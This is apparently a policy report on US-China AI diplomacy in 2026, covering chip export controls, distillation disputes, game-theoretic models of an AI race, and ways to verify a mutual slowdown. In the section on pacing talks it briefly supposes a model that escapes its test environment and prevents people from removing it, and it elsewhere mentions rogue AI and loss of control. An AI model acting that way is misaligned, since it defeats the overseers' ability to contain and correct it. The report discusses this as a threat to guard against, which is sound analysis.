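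A change of president matters more for a slowdown than for the nuclear promise made in Lima, because China would lose nothing if the next president abandoned that promise. If Chinese laboratories held back for two years and a new administration then abandoned the deal, American companies would restart with many times more computing power than their Chinese competitors. Short terms would reduce that risk. For instance, a limit could lapse every six months unless both sides renewed it. Elections can also bring in people who want more restraint, and after November's results Beijing can't assume that the US government in 2029 will be as hostile to limits as this one.

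## How do chip controls and accusations of model copying affect the talks?

While the two governments were arranging talks about AI in 2026, Washington tightened its limits on advanced chips and threatened to punish Chinese companies for copying American models. Beijing kept a ban on several critical minerals in reserve and drafted export controls on its own AI. Chinese officials had already complained in Geneva about the chip limits. A proposal to slow the race would revive that dispute, because it too would restrict how powerful a model China could build.

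### How the American controls work

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which specialised chips do in parallel. The American company Nvidia designs the best of them. A laboratory with more chips can train bigger models, test more ideas and serve more customers. Chips would matter even more once AI did AI research, because the AI systems doing that research would run on them too.

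The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires a licence to export chips above a set performance to China, and it can refuse one. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told The Wire China that the rules also cover chipmaking equipment and even advice from people with American connections on using clusters of chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that the controls rest on an outdated assumption that chips are the "chokepoint" of AI. Smugglers get around the rules, and developers can get more out of each chip with better algorithms. Even so, the article accepts that the controls have probably limited Chinese companies' computing power.

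Trump first loosened the chip export rules. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). Beijing reportedly planned to limit purchases and exclude the chips from its subsidy programmes. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence and that there was a "paucity of orders".

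The new rule of 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, did the opposite. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips had been renting them in other countries. In July, for example, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand with Nvidia's far more advanced GB300 chips, probably for training, as Baptista reports. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing crossed a border to the customer.

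Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that it knows will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company. The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS's authority to impose parts of it is unclear, because BIS had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

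### Why Beijing hears containment

Suppose Washington proposed, as a safety measure, that both countries limit the computing power used to train any one model. Chinese officials would notice that the limit affected Chinese laboratories in much the same way as a chip shortage, and that the chip controls would presumably stay in place too, so China would face two restrictions and the United States one.

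Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise, Thorbecke reports. The November rule added to that suspicion. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He meant that Washington was applying its law to dealings between China and third countries, such as a Chinese company renting computers in Malaysia. The rule's low threshold also supports his case, because a cluster of 750 chips is small by frontier standards. The rule therefore affects many companies that are far from building superintelligence, although it exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

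Some Americans want both safety and a bigger lead. Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls under Biden, would combine narrow safety talks with tighter controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible", as Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports. Washington could then choose the rules it liked best and press China to adopt them. Anthropic argues that the lead itself is good for safety, because if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would hurry their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

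That argument is reasonable if the lead is large enough to let American companies relax, but so far it hasn't been. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, objected that a strategy that attributes Chinese progress to loopholes and illicit copying "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

### Chips for safety

Washington also suspects China's motives. McGuire thinks China sees the American wish for talks as a chance to win concessions that would help it catch up. He fears a trade, often called "chips for safety", in which the United States eases its controls on advanced chips and China promises stronger safety measures. China could then abandon its promise or carry it out half-heartedly, and still use for years the chips it had already received.

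Singer believes China has become more serious about extreme risks but still thinks Washington should reject the trade in 2026, as it did in 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the talks. Thorbecke agrees for a different reason, arguing that dangers to everyone shouldn't be used as leverage in a trade dispute.

Mallaby makes the most serious case for trading looser chip controls for an AI safety agreement with China. He supported the controls in 2023, when he expected them to give the United States a big lead. By the spring of 2026 he thought they had left China only about six months behind. Chinese laboratories were also publishing open-weight models, and he was sure that criminals and terrorists would eventually get hold of one as dangerous as Claude Mythos. He wants both governments to review models before release and prevent the weights of the most powerful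 ones from being published. He argues that loosening the controls in exchange for China's agreement to this would be "worth considering", but he would not give them up without getting something in return.

He admits that his evidence about China is thin. It comes from about 30 conversations over eight days, in which people kept bringing up safety unprompted. His translator warned him that the Communist Party was mostly unwilling to do anything but accelerate.

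The larger disagreement is about what the controls are worth. McGuire expects the chip shortage to hurt China more as models need more computing power, so the United States would get less for lifting the controls now than it would later. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* finds that the controls have slowed China's catching up but can only delay it, which would be a reason to trade them while they still have value. Views on the controls also depend on how close people think superintelligence is. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* makes a case for looser controls that holds only if superintelligence is not close. People who think it is close have the most urgent reason to want a deal with China, but also the strongest reason to keep chips out of China's hands.

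Trump has already relaxed one control for money. He let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a share of the revenue, apparently without asking for any safety commitment. He has since suggested that Nvidia could sell China its newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China is buying few H200s, so offering more would probably achieve little. To interest Beijing, an offer would have to include Blackwell chips now, or the machines to make its own chips, and Washington guards those most closely.

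Mallaby's proposed deal would also leave most of the race unrestricted, because it concerns the release of models. He says one could also imagine limits on the US-China arms race, but he treats criminals obtaining dangerous models as the more likely threat.

### The dispute over copying

In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. It might ask a strong model a million programming questions, save the answers, and train its own model to answer the same way. The developer's model gains some of the strong model's skill without the developer having to repeat all the work behind it. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but American laboratories object when a competitor uses false accounts to do it to theirs.

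On 23 April 2026, three weeks before the Beijing summit, Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of copying American frontier models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". According to *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (Eadicicco, 2026), he said they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection. Kratsios also warned that the copies could lack the originals' safeguards, so the accusation was partly about safety. He promised to share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the culprits accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

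The dispute worsened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Kratsios said the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The Entity List is the Commerce Department's export blacklist.

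China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, replied on 27 July that the accusations had no factual basis and called the threats "AI hegemonism". It argued that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American ones and that some led in certain skills. The first point is weak, since fast copying would also produce close release dates, but a lead in some skills is harder to explain by copying alone. The ministry also complained of double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In making that comparison, it overlooked Kratsios's distinction between ordinary and covert distillation. Building on a model that its owner has published for anyone to use is different from getting into a closed one through thousands of fake accounts.

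Neither government has published enough evidence to settle how much copying matters. Just Security supports sanctions but concedes that the public record doesn't show how central distillation is to any Chinese laboratory's work. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, fears that copying lets China keep pace just as AI begins to speed up AI research. But if Chinese laboratories depend heavily on American models, an American pause would leave them with nothing new to copy, and China would find it harder to pull ahead than Bessent suggests. If they depend on American models only a little, Bessent's warning about a pause is more convincing, but copying is a smaller problem.

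Sanctions could become a bargaining tool. Just Security points out that a president who is allowed but not required to impose them can hold off if Chinese laboratories stop copying American models. Such a deal would protect American companies' property, but it would not limit how fast anyone trained the next model. Meanwhile, each new accusation gives Chinese officials another reason to see talks about dangerous models as aimed at Chinese ones. China's commerce ministry nevertheless ended its angry statement by asking for more dialogue on AI.

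### What China can withhold

China can restrict exports too. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. The government said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

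The proposal protects Chinese technology without doing much damage to Beijing's promise of open AI for poorer countries. It also gives Chinese officials practice in deciding which models are too sensitive to send abroad, a skill that any agreement on dangerous models would require.

Minerals are China's stronger source of leverage. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, which goes into semiconductors, and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In December 2024, after Biden widened the chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that China's general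 licensing rules and its prohibition on sales to American military users still apply.

China used this leverage in the autumn of 2025. On 29 September the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Ten days later China announced controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The controls covered even some goods that foreign companies made outside China with Chinese materials, according to Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025). After Trump and Xi met in Busan, both sides suspended their measures. China had won relief from an American technology control without promising anything about AI safety, and it may reasonably expect mineral controls to work better than safety promises next time.

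### Do the controls prevent talks or prompt them?

Some critics say the chip controls make serious talks impossible, while Bessent and McGuire think China talks because America is strong. The events of 2026 partly test these views. Besides the measures already described, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to its list of Chinese military companies in June, and two weeks later Beijing restricted 56 American entities, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* (2026). In October, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports.

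| 2026 | Trade or technology measure | What happened next in the talks |
|---|---|---|
| January | Washington approves limited H200 sales | No official AI talks for months |
| April | Kratsios's memo on copying | Trump and Xi agree in May to hold talks |
| June | Pentagon list; Chinese restrictions on 56 entities | Preparations continue |
| July | Bessent threatens sanctions; Beijing protests | First session on 20 September |
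| October | US agencies drop Chinese AI; Beijing drafts export controls | Trump and Xi discuss AI on 19 November |
| 16 November | Rule on remote access | The presidents meet as planned; the session due on 27 November is unconfirmed |

Beijing kept coming to meetings after accusations, blacklistings and threats, so chip controls don't prevent all talks on AI. The prospect of more controls also gave it a reason to attend. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls" and that its officials should negotiate "night and day" before the G20 summit, according to The Straits Times.

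November may be the exception. In early September Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue, and Washington announced a new one 11 days before the next session was due. If Beijing cancelled that session in protest, the critics have a point. But Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that safety talks had become less likely for another reason. After a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China, she said, Beijing saw officials in Washington fighting one another and didn't know whom to talk to.

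The sequence can't show that pressure caused the talks either. Mythos alarmed both governments in the same month as Kratsios's memo, and the expiring trade truce would have brought the two economic teams together anyway. The sequence also doesn't show what would have happened without any controls. The H200 approval is weak evidence on that question because it was a small concession and came before Mythos.

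The table doesn't show whether the controls affect talks about the race itself, since that subject stayed off the published agenda both when Washington loosened its rules and when it tightened them. The argument that they do rests on incentives. The controls give China a good reason to attend meetings and ask about chips, but much less reason to discuss slowing down while it believes it can catch up, because it would be offering to limit its own laboratories while Washington kept limiting their chip supplies.

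## Would either side gain from mutual restraint, and could it be checked?

If the United States and China set aside their dispute over chips, each would still have to decide whether it prefers mutual restraint to a race, and whether it would keep a promise to hold back when it might gain by breaking it. A government can prefer mutual restraint and still have good reason to cheat, as a simple hypothetical game shows.

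### An illustrative game

In a simple game, two governments each choose either to race to superintelligence or to hold back. The numbers here are made up to illustrate the reasoning. Reaching superintelligence first is worth 10 points, reaching it second is worth 2, and sharing it is worth 6 to each government, which is also the average result of a safe race with even odds. A catastrophe leaves each government with −20, whoever caused it. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is p. If only one races, it can be a little more careful, so the chance is 0.75p. If both hold back, the chance is assumed to be zero.

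Each payoff is an average weighted by probability. If both governments race, each gets 6 points with probability 1 − p and −20 with probability p, which averages to 6 − 26p. If only one races, it gets 10 points with probability 1 − 0.75p and −20 with probability 0.75p, which averages to 10 − 22.5p.

| What happens | Payoff to the government | p = 5% | p = 30% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
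| It races alone | 10 − 22.5p | 8.9 | 3.3 | −1.3 |
| Both race | 6 − 26p | 4.7 | −1.8 | −7.0 |
| It holds back alone | 2 − 16.5p | 1.2 | −3.0 | −6.3 |

At p = 5%, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing earns it 8.9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 4.7 instead of 1.2 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 4.7 when both could have had 6 by holding back.

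At p = 30%, a government does better to hold back if its rival does (6 against 3.3), but to race if its rival races (−1.8 against −3.0). This is a coordination game, and the result depends on trust. The game takes this form once p passes about 18%, where the payoff from racing alone, 10 − 22.5p, falls to 6. At p = 20%, a government should hold back only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will, but at p = 30%, being 29% sure is enough. Above about 42%, holding back is best whatever the rival does, because joining the race adds more danger than a share of the prize is worth.

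In this game, both governments do better under mutual restraint than in a mutual race whenever the danger is above zero, so the difficulty is making restraint last. This assumes that a delayed prize is no worse than an early one. If waiting meant years without new medicines or economic growth, and this reduced each side's 6 points by more than 1.3, a government that put the danger at 5% would prefer the race.

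The probability of catastrophe at which a government would switch from racing to holding back also depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it left both sides with −100 instead of −20, a government that trusted its rival would hold back at any probability above about 5%. Two governments could therefore agree on the odds and still choose differently if one imagined a very bad accident and the other imagined the end of humanity.

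### When the governments disagree about the danger

Suppose a relaxed government believes that p is 5% and a worried one believes that it is 30%. The relaxed government races whatever its rival does. The worried government can predict this, and by its own estimate racing too is less bad than stopping alone. Both therefore race, although the worried government would have stopped if it could have trusted its rival to stop. Disagreement about p is enough to prevent restraint, even if neither government is hostile or dishonest.

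Even by its own estimate, the relaxed government would still gain from a deal that neither side could break, because it values mutual restraint at 6 and a mutual race at only 4.7. Suppose inspectors sometimes catch cheating early enough for the other country to restart its own programme. Cheating is then worth 4.7 if they catch it in time and 8.9 if they don't. If they catch 69% of cases in time, cheating is worth 6 on average, no more than keeping the deal. Good inspection could therefore partly make up for the disagreement about danger, but not entirely, because a government that saw no danger would gain nothing from the deal.

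This works only if the threat to restart is believable. A government that puts the danger at 30% would restart, but one that puts it at 50% would not, because it expects to do better by holding back alone (−6.3) than by joining the race (−7.0). A rival that knew this could cheat without triggering a restart, so a government that considers the danger high enough may be unable to enforce a deal.

### What the published models add

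*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely, and so does greater enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another succeed.

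Their strangest result is that knowing more about each other's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams would mind a rival's success as much as a disaster, and cutting corners counts for as much as skill. The formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows how capable either team is, and 67% if everybody knows, because a leader that sees its rival close behind drops precautions to stay ahead. If the teams minded a rival's success half as much, the 67% would fall to 42%. Ideally, then, inspectors would learn whether a country was complying but as little as possible about how good its models were, since that knowledge could make the race worse if the deal collapsed.

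*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, compares what a country gains by hurrying with c, the shared harm that follows if anyone hurries. The gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of arriving first, B is the value of arriving second, and x is a careful country's chance of beating a hasty one. The two countries face a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a coordination game if it is smaller. If A is 10 and B is 2, as in the illustration, and a careful country still wins a quarter of the time, hurrying gains 2 points before counting the harm, so restraint can hold only if c is more than 2.

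They also let the game run for many rounds, with AGI possible in each. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A Chinese leader who expects AI to spread gradually through factories is in roughly that position, while a laboratory head who expects recursive self-improvement next year is not.

Several authors think the real race is already a problem of trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reason for racing, the belief that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to fear the race. It says a race would make war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy more likely, so states that put survival first should prefer to cooperate. The argument is weak where it moves from power to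 danger, because a president might believe that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful but that American engineers would keep it obedient, and so want to hurry. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, adds risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) is the closest published match to the illustration. It models two states that can each race or pause, and assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In one version of the model, equal rivals in a winner-takes-all contest both race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, the outcome depends on whether they trust each other,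 and above that both pause even without trust. If the states are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence, these thresholds can fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is then less likely to decide who wins.

Their model also has an outcome called subversion, which can't occur in the symmetrical illustration. A country that is well ahead pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the country behind sees a chance to win and races. This is roughly what Bessent predicts when he says China would not pause.

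Roussel and colleagues conclude that conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, because fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence is mostly open letters, American opinion polls and Western government measures from 2023 and 2024, including a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. Little of it concerns opinion in Beijing. Like Abraham and colleagues, they also assume that both countries see the same danger, and leave differing beliefs for later work. This is a serious gap for the United States and China, since the worried government in the illustration gave up on restraint solely because of what its rival believed.

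### Companies, head starts and frozen leads

The illustration treats each country as one player, but many private companies compete with one another in the United States, as Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. A treaty with China would not reassure OpenAI if it suspected Anthropic of quietly carrying on.

The even odds are also unrealistic. Suppose the United States would win 80% of races. A safe race is then worth 8.4 to the United States on average and 3.6 to China. If both governments put the danger at 5%, racing is worth 7.0 to Washington, more than the 6 it would get from an equal share. It would accept an equal share only if it thought the danger was above about 8%. It would most like to freeze its lead, which would give it the 8.4 without the danger.

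A freeze that leaves China in second place is worth 3.6 to it, more than the 2.4 it could expect from a dangerous race it would probably lose. But that is true only if Chinese leaders accept that the odds are 80% against them. If they expect to catch up and think the odds are even, racing is worth 4.7 to them, more than the freeze. The measured gap of about seven months doesn't settle who is right about the odds. So two governments can agree completely about the danger and still fail to reach a bargain because they disagree about who is going to win.

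### What inspectors could count

Promises alone would probably not hold. In the illustration, a government that puts the danger at 5% gains by breaking its word, and one that puts it at 30% keeps its word only if it trusts the other side to do the same. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, similarly says that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks.

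Sullivan expects checking to be harder than in nuclear arms control, because missiles and warheads have signatures that others can detect and algorithms don't. Most proposals therefore count hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms because they are physical objects. Few companies can make them. The UN brief says that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of eight proposals, only three firms produce the fast memory that goes with those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

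| What inspectors would check | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Follow each one from the factory to a registered site | Chinese factories would have to admit inspectors too |
| Existing chips | Declarations, sales records and counts on site | Owners can leave chips off the list |
| Data centres | Satellites, electricity records and visits | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
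| Training runs | Cameras, power and network meters, repeating part of a logged run | Training can resemble ordinary use |
| Models | Tests from outside, or examination of the weights and code | Outside tests can miss abilities; inside access allows copying |

Koopmanschap and Barten find that hidden chips are the hardest part of checking mutual restraint. The world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to a company. Another 1.1 million are somewhere in China. Excluding those that investigators could probably still trace, roughly a million chips are unaccounted for.

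Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In a test, one image-recognition program found every such site but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips needs the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might go unnoticed if it were concealed.

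How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would cap the computing used to train one model, with ceilings ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. At typical efficiency, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could break the lowest ceiling in about three days but would need about eight years to break the highest. A high ceiling is therefore much easier to police, though it also permits much more dangerous models. The ceiling also has to come down over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

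This is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. According to the paper, inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Nuclear history suggests this would not be enough. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023), early international inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a bomb.

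The export controls also complicate chip declarations, because Washington could blacklist a Chinese company that declared smuggled Nvidia chips. Without some kind of amnesty, the companies with the most smuggled chips would have the strongest reason not to declare them.

### Why inspecting a model looks like spying

Unlike counting missiles, inspecting a model's weights might let an inspector steal the thing being inspected, because the weights are a file and anyone who copies the file has the model. The training code and data are nearly as sensitive, and the same data centre may also hold the secrets of banks, factories or an intelligence service.

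Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint safety tests could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies and government data. Many in China would probably find "white-box" inspection, which examines a model's internal workings, unacceptable. Beijing would accept only "black-box" arrangements, which give outsiders no access to those workings, but the same experts recognize that promises made on those terms would be hard to verify or enforce.

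Washington would surely object as well. It already accuses Chinese developers of copying American models through ordinary customer accounts, so it is very unlikely to give Chinese inspectors access to the weights. Harack and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that would prove compliance also makes a country feel less safe. Nuclear negotiators faced the same trade-off, and Baker notes that they came under pressure to protect both state and commercial secrets.

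The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. To enforce a rule that no model may be able to design a pathogen, inspectors have to test what models can do. To enforce a cap on the computing used in training, they need to know how many chips ran, for how long and on what sort of task, but not what the model learned. This still reveals commercial information, such as how large a company's next model will be, but far less than handing over the weights would. That may be why so many proposals cap computing even though it is only a rough measure of danger.

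### What the newest proposals would allow

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty from researchers at MIRI, takes the strictest approach. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps training but lets people keep using today's safe AI. Inspectors would monitor chips through built-in mechanisms and tamper-proof cameras. If they couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Monitoring would cover clusters as small as 16 H100s, which no satellite could find.

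The draft has to separate training from ordinary use, because the same chips do both. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering a customer's question takes only a few, so the draft would limit the links between chips. This distinction is getting weaker because newer training methods use much of their computing to have the model attempt tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers. A few thousand AI agents doing AI research would look similar. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban some research, though inspectors would find work on better algorithms far harder to detect than a building full of chips.

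Harack and colleagues try to deal with the espionage objection directly. Their scheme combines special-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres with one data centre that both countries have verified and that can check secret information without revealing it. It might work roughly like this:

1. Engineers from both countries examine the shared centre's chips and software before it opens.
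2. A company sends in encrypted records of a training run, including snapshots of the model at different stages.
3. A program that both governments have approved repeats a stretch of the run and checks that it leads from one snapshot to the next.
4. Only the verdict leaves the building.

An American inspector would learn that a DeepSeek run had stayed under the ceiling, but nothing about how DeepSeek trained the model. The method can't reveal a run the company never declared, so it would still have to be combined with chip counts.

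Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that countries could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious work. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for instance that developers would learn to spread training over many small sites. They expected rules on AI weapons to stay hard to verify even after that work. If so, the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be harder to check than a cap on training, though much easier to announce.

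The AI Futures Project, an American research group, based *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) on such checks. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that each country would know where all the chips were, so neither could cheat and the deal would not rest on trust. Several critics replied that this amounted to a "global panopticon". That seems exaggerated for a register of specialised chips in large data centres. The complaint would be fairer if the ceiling fell so low that inspectors had to look for a few dozen chips in an office basement.

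Scher and Thiergart raise a different worry, that it may be very difficult to design checks that still work when the cheating side has highly capable AI helping it. A pause might be harder to police if it began late, when both sides were already running very strong models.

### How long would a country have to react?

Catching a cheat is useful only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how that time changes during a pause. In the main example, one country is six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap narrows.

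Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors have to work faster and faster, and in the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two governments after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it means the governments never sign. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only about 11 months.

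Inspections can deter cheating without being nearly perfect. In Gan's scenario, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough at the start of the pause. The illustration above requires 69% because its governments have less to lose from a race.

The dates come from assumed values, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of those values. The example also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. In the same model, a leader that waited until the scheduled restart would still reach the most advanced stage first, so a Chinese breakout might frighten Washington more than it harmed the United States. The direction of the result is easier to believe than the dates. It also suggests capping the production of new chips, as two of the eight proposals would do. If the stock of chips grew more slowly, a secret programme would gain speed more slowly too.

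The example suggests that near equals would find it harder to agree on a pause. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the governments would never reach an agreement at the normal cost of monitoring. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the pressure to race is greatest when the two sides are level. China's progress would therefore make a pause more acceptable to Beijing, because it would no longer lock China into second place, but would also make the pause harder to check.

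Washington could prepare to verify a pause before deciding that it wants one. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends a government-industry consortium on verification, hardware for testing the methods, and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The same recommendations include tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. Gan's model supports combining the two from Washington's point of view, because a slower follower gives the leader more time to react. But tighter controls would give companies in China more reason to hide the chips that inspectors would need to count.

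## Should talks aim at the race itself or at narrower risks?

Washington could use the new dialogue to ask Beijing whether it would slow its AI development, or to discuss only narrower subjects, such as testing models and keeping them away from terrorists. Some supporters of the narrower approach think relations are too strained for anything else, while others hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones.

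### Asking about pacing outright

The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to discuss the pacing of AI development at the September session. It argues that people trying to keep AI under control need time more than chips, energy or money, and that the two governments together could give them more time. The governments would not have to trust each other, as long as each understood what it could lose. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, has worked hard to remove threats to its rule, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could be such a threat.

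The think tank proposed five results for the session and the summit that followed. By early December the governments had agreed on one of them and part of another.

| Proposed result | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed in September as the incident channel; no published rules |
| A narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that would call for pacing | None published |
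| A working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to pace development | A recurring dialogue, but no announced group on pacing |
| A joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI | None |
| A presidential statement on loss of control, with a promise to discuss pacing | A promise to discuss "risks and benefits" |

None of the five would slow a laboratory. The definition comes closest, because it would settle in advance which dangers should make the two sides consider slowing down. For instance, they might agree that a model is a genuine threat if it can escape from a test environment and prevent people from removing it.

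The proposal on research could help even if only one side adopted it. The think tank argues that better methods of controlling AI give nobody a lasting competitive advantage, since a rival's runaway model would still be dangerous. If Americans published their methods and China published nothing, Chinese developers might still build those methods into their open-weight models.

China may not want to slow down. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March, and doubts that a country catching up so fast would agree to stop. This is a good reason to expect a refusal but a weaker reason not to ask China to slow down, since a refusal would at least replace Bessent's prediction with an answer. A more serious risk is that asking would confirm Chinese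 suspicions that American safety proposals are traps, which could spoil discussions of accidents and terrorism that both sides want.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, rejects treating AI as a class of weapons. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping things, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy that go into it. But inspectors can count chips, so arms control may have more to offer than the institute suggests. Still, its argument points to a real drawback of limiting AI. Unlike a country that gives up missiles, one that limits its training runs may also lose medicines and economic growth.

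James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said in October that arms control was not a suitable framework for now. His reasons, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), were that the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control negotiations need. He would begin with standards, principles and guidelines.

### Safety in parallel

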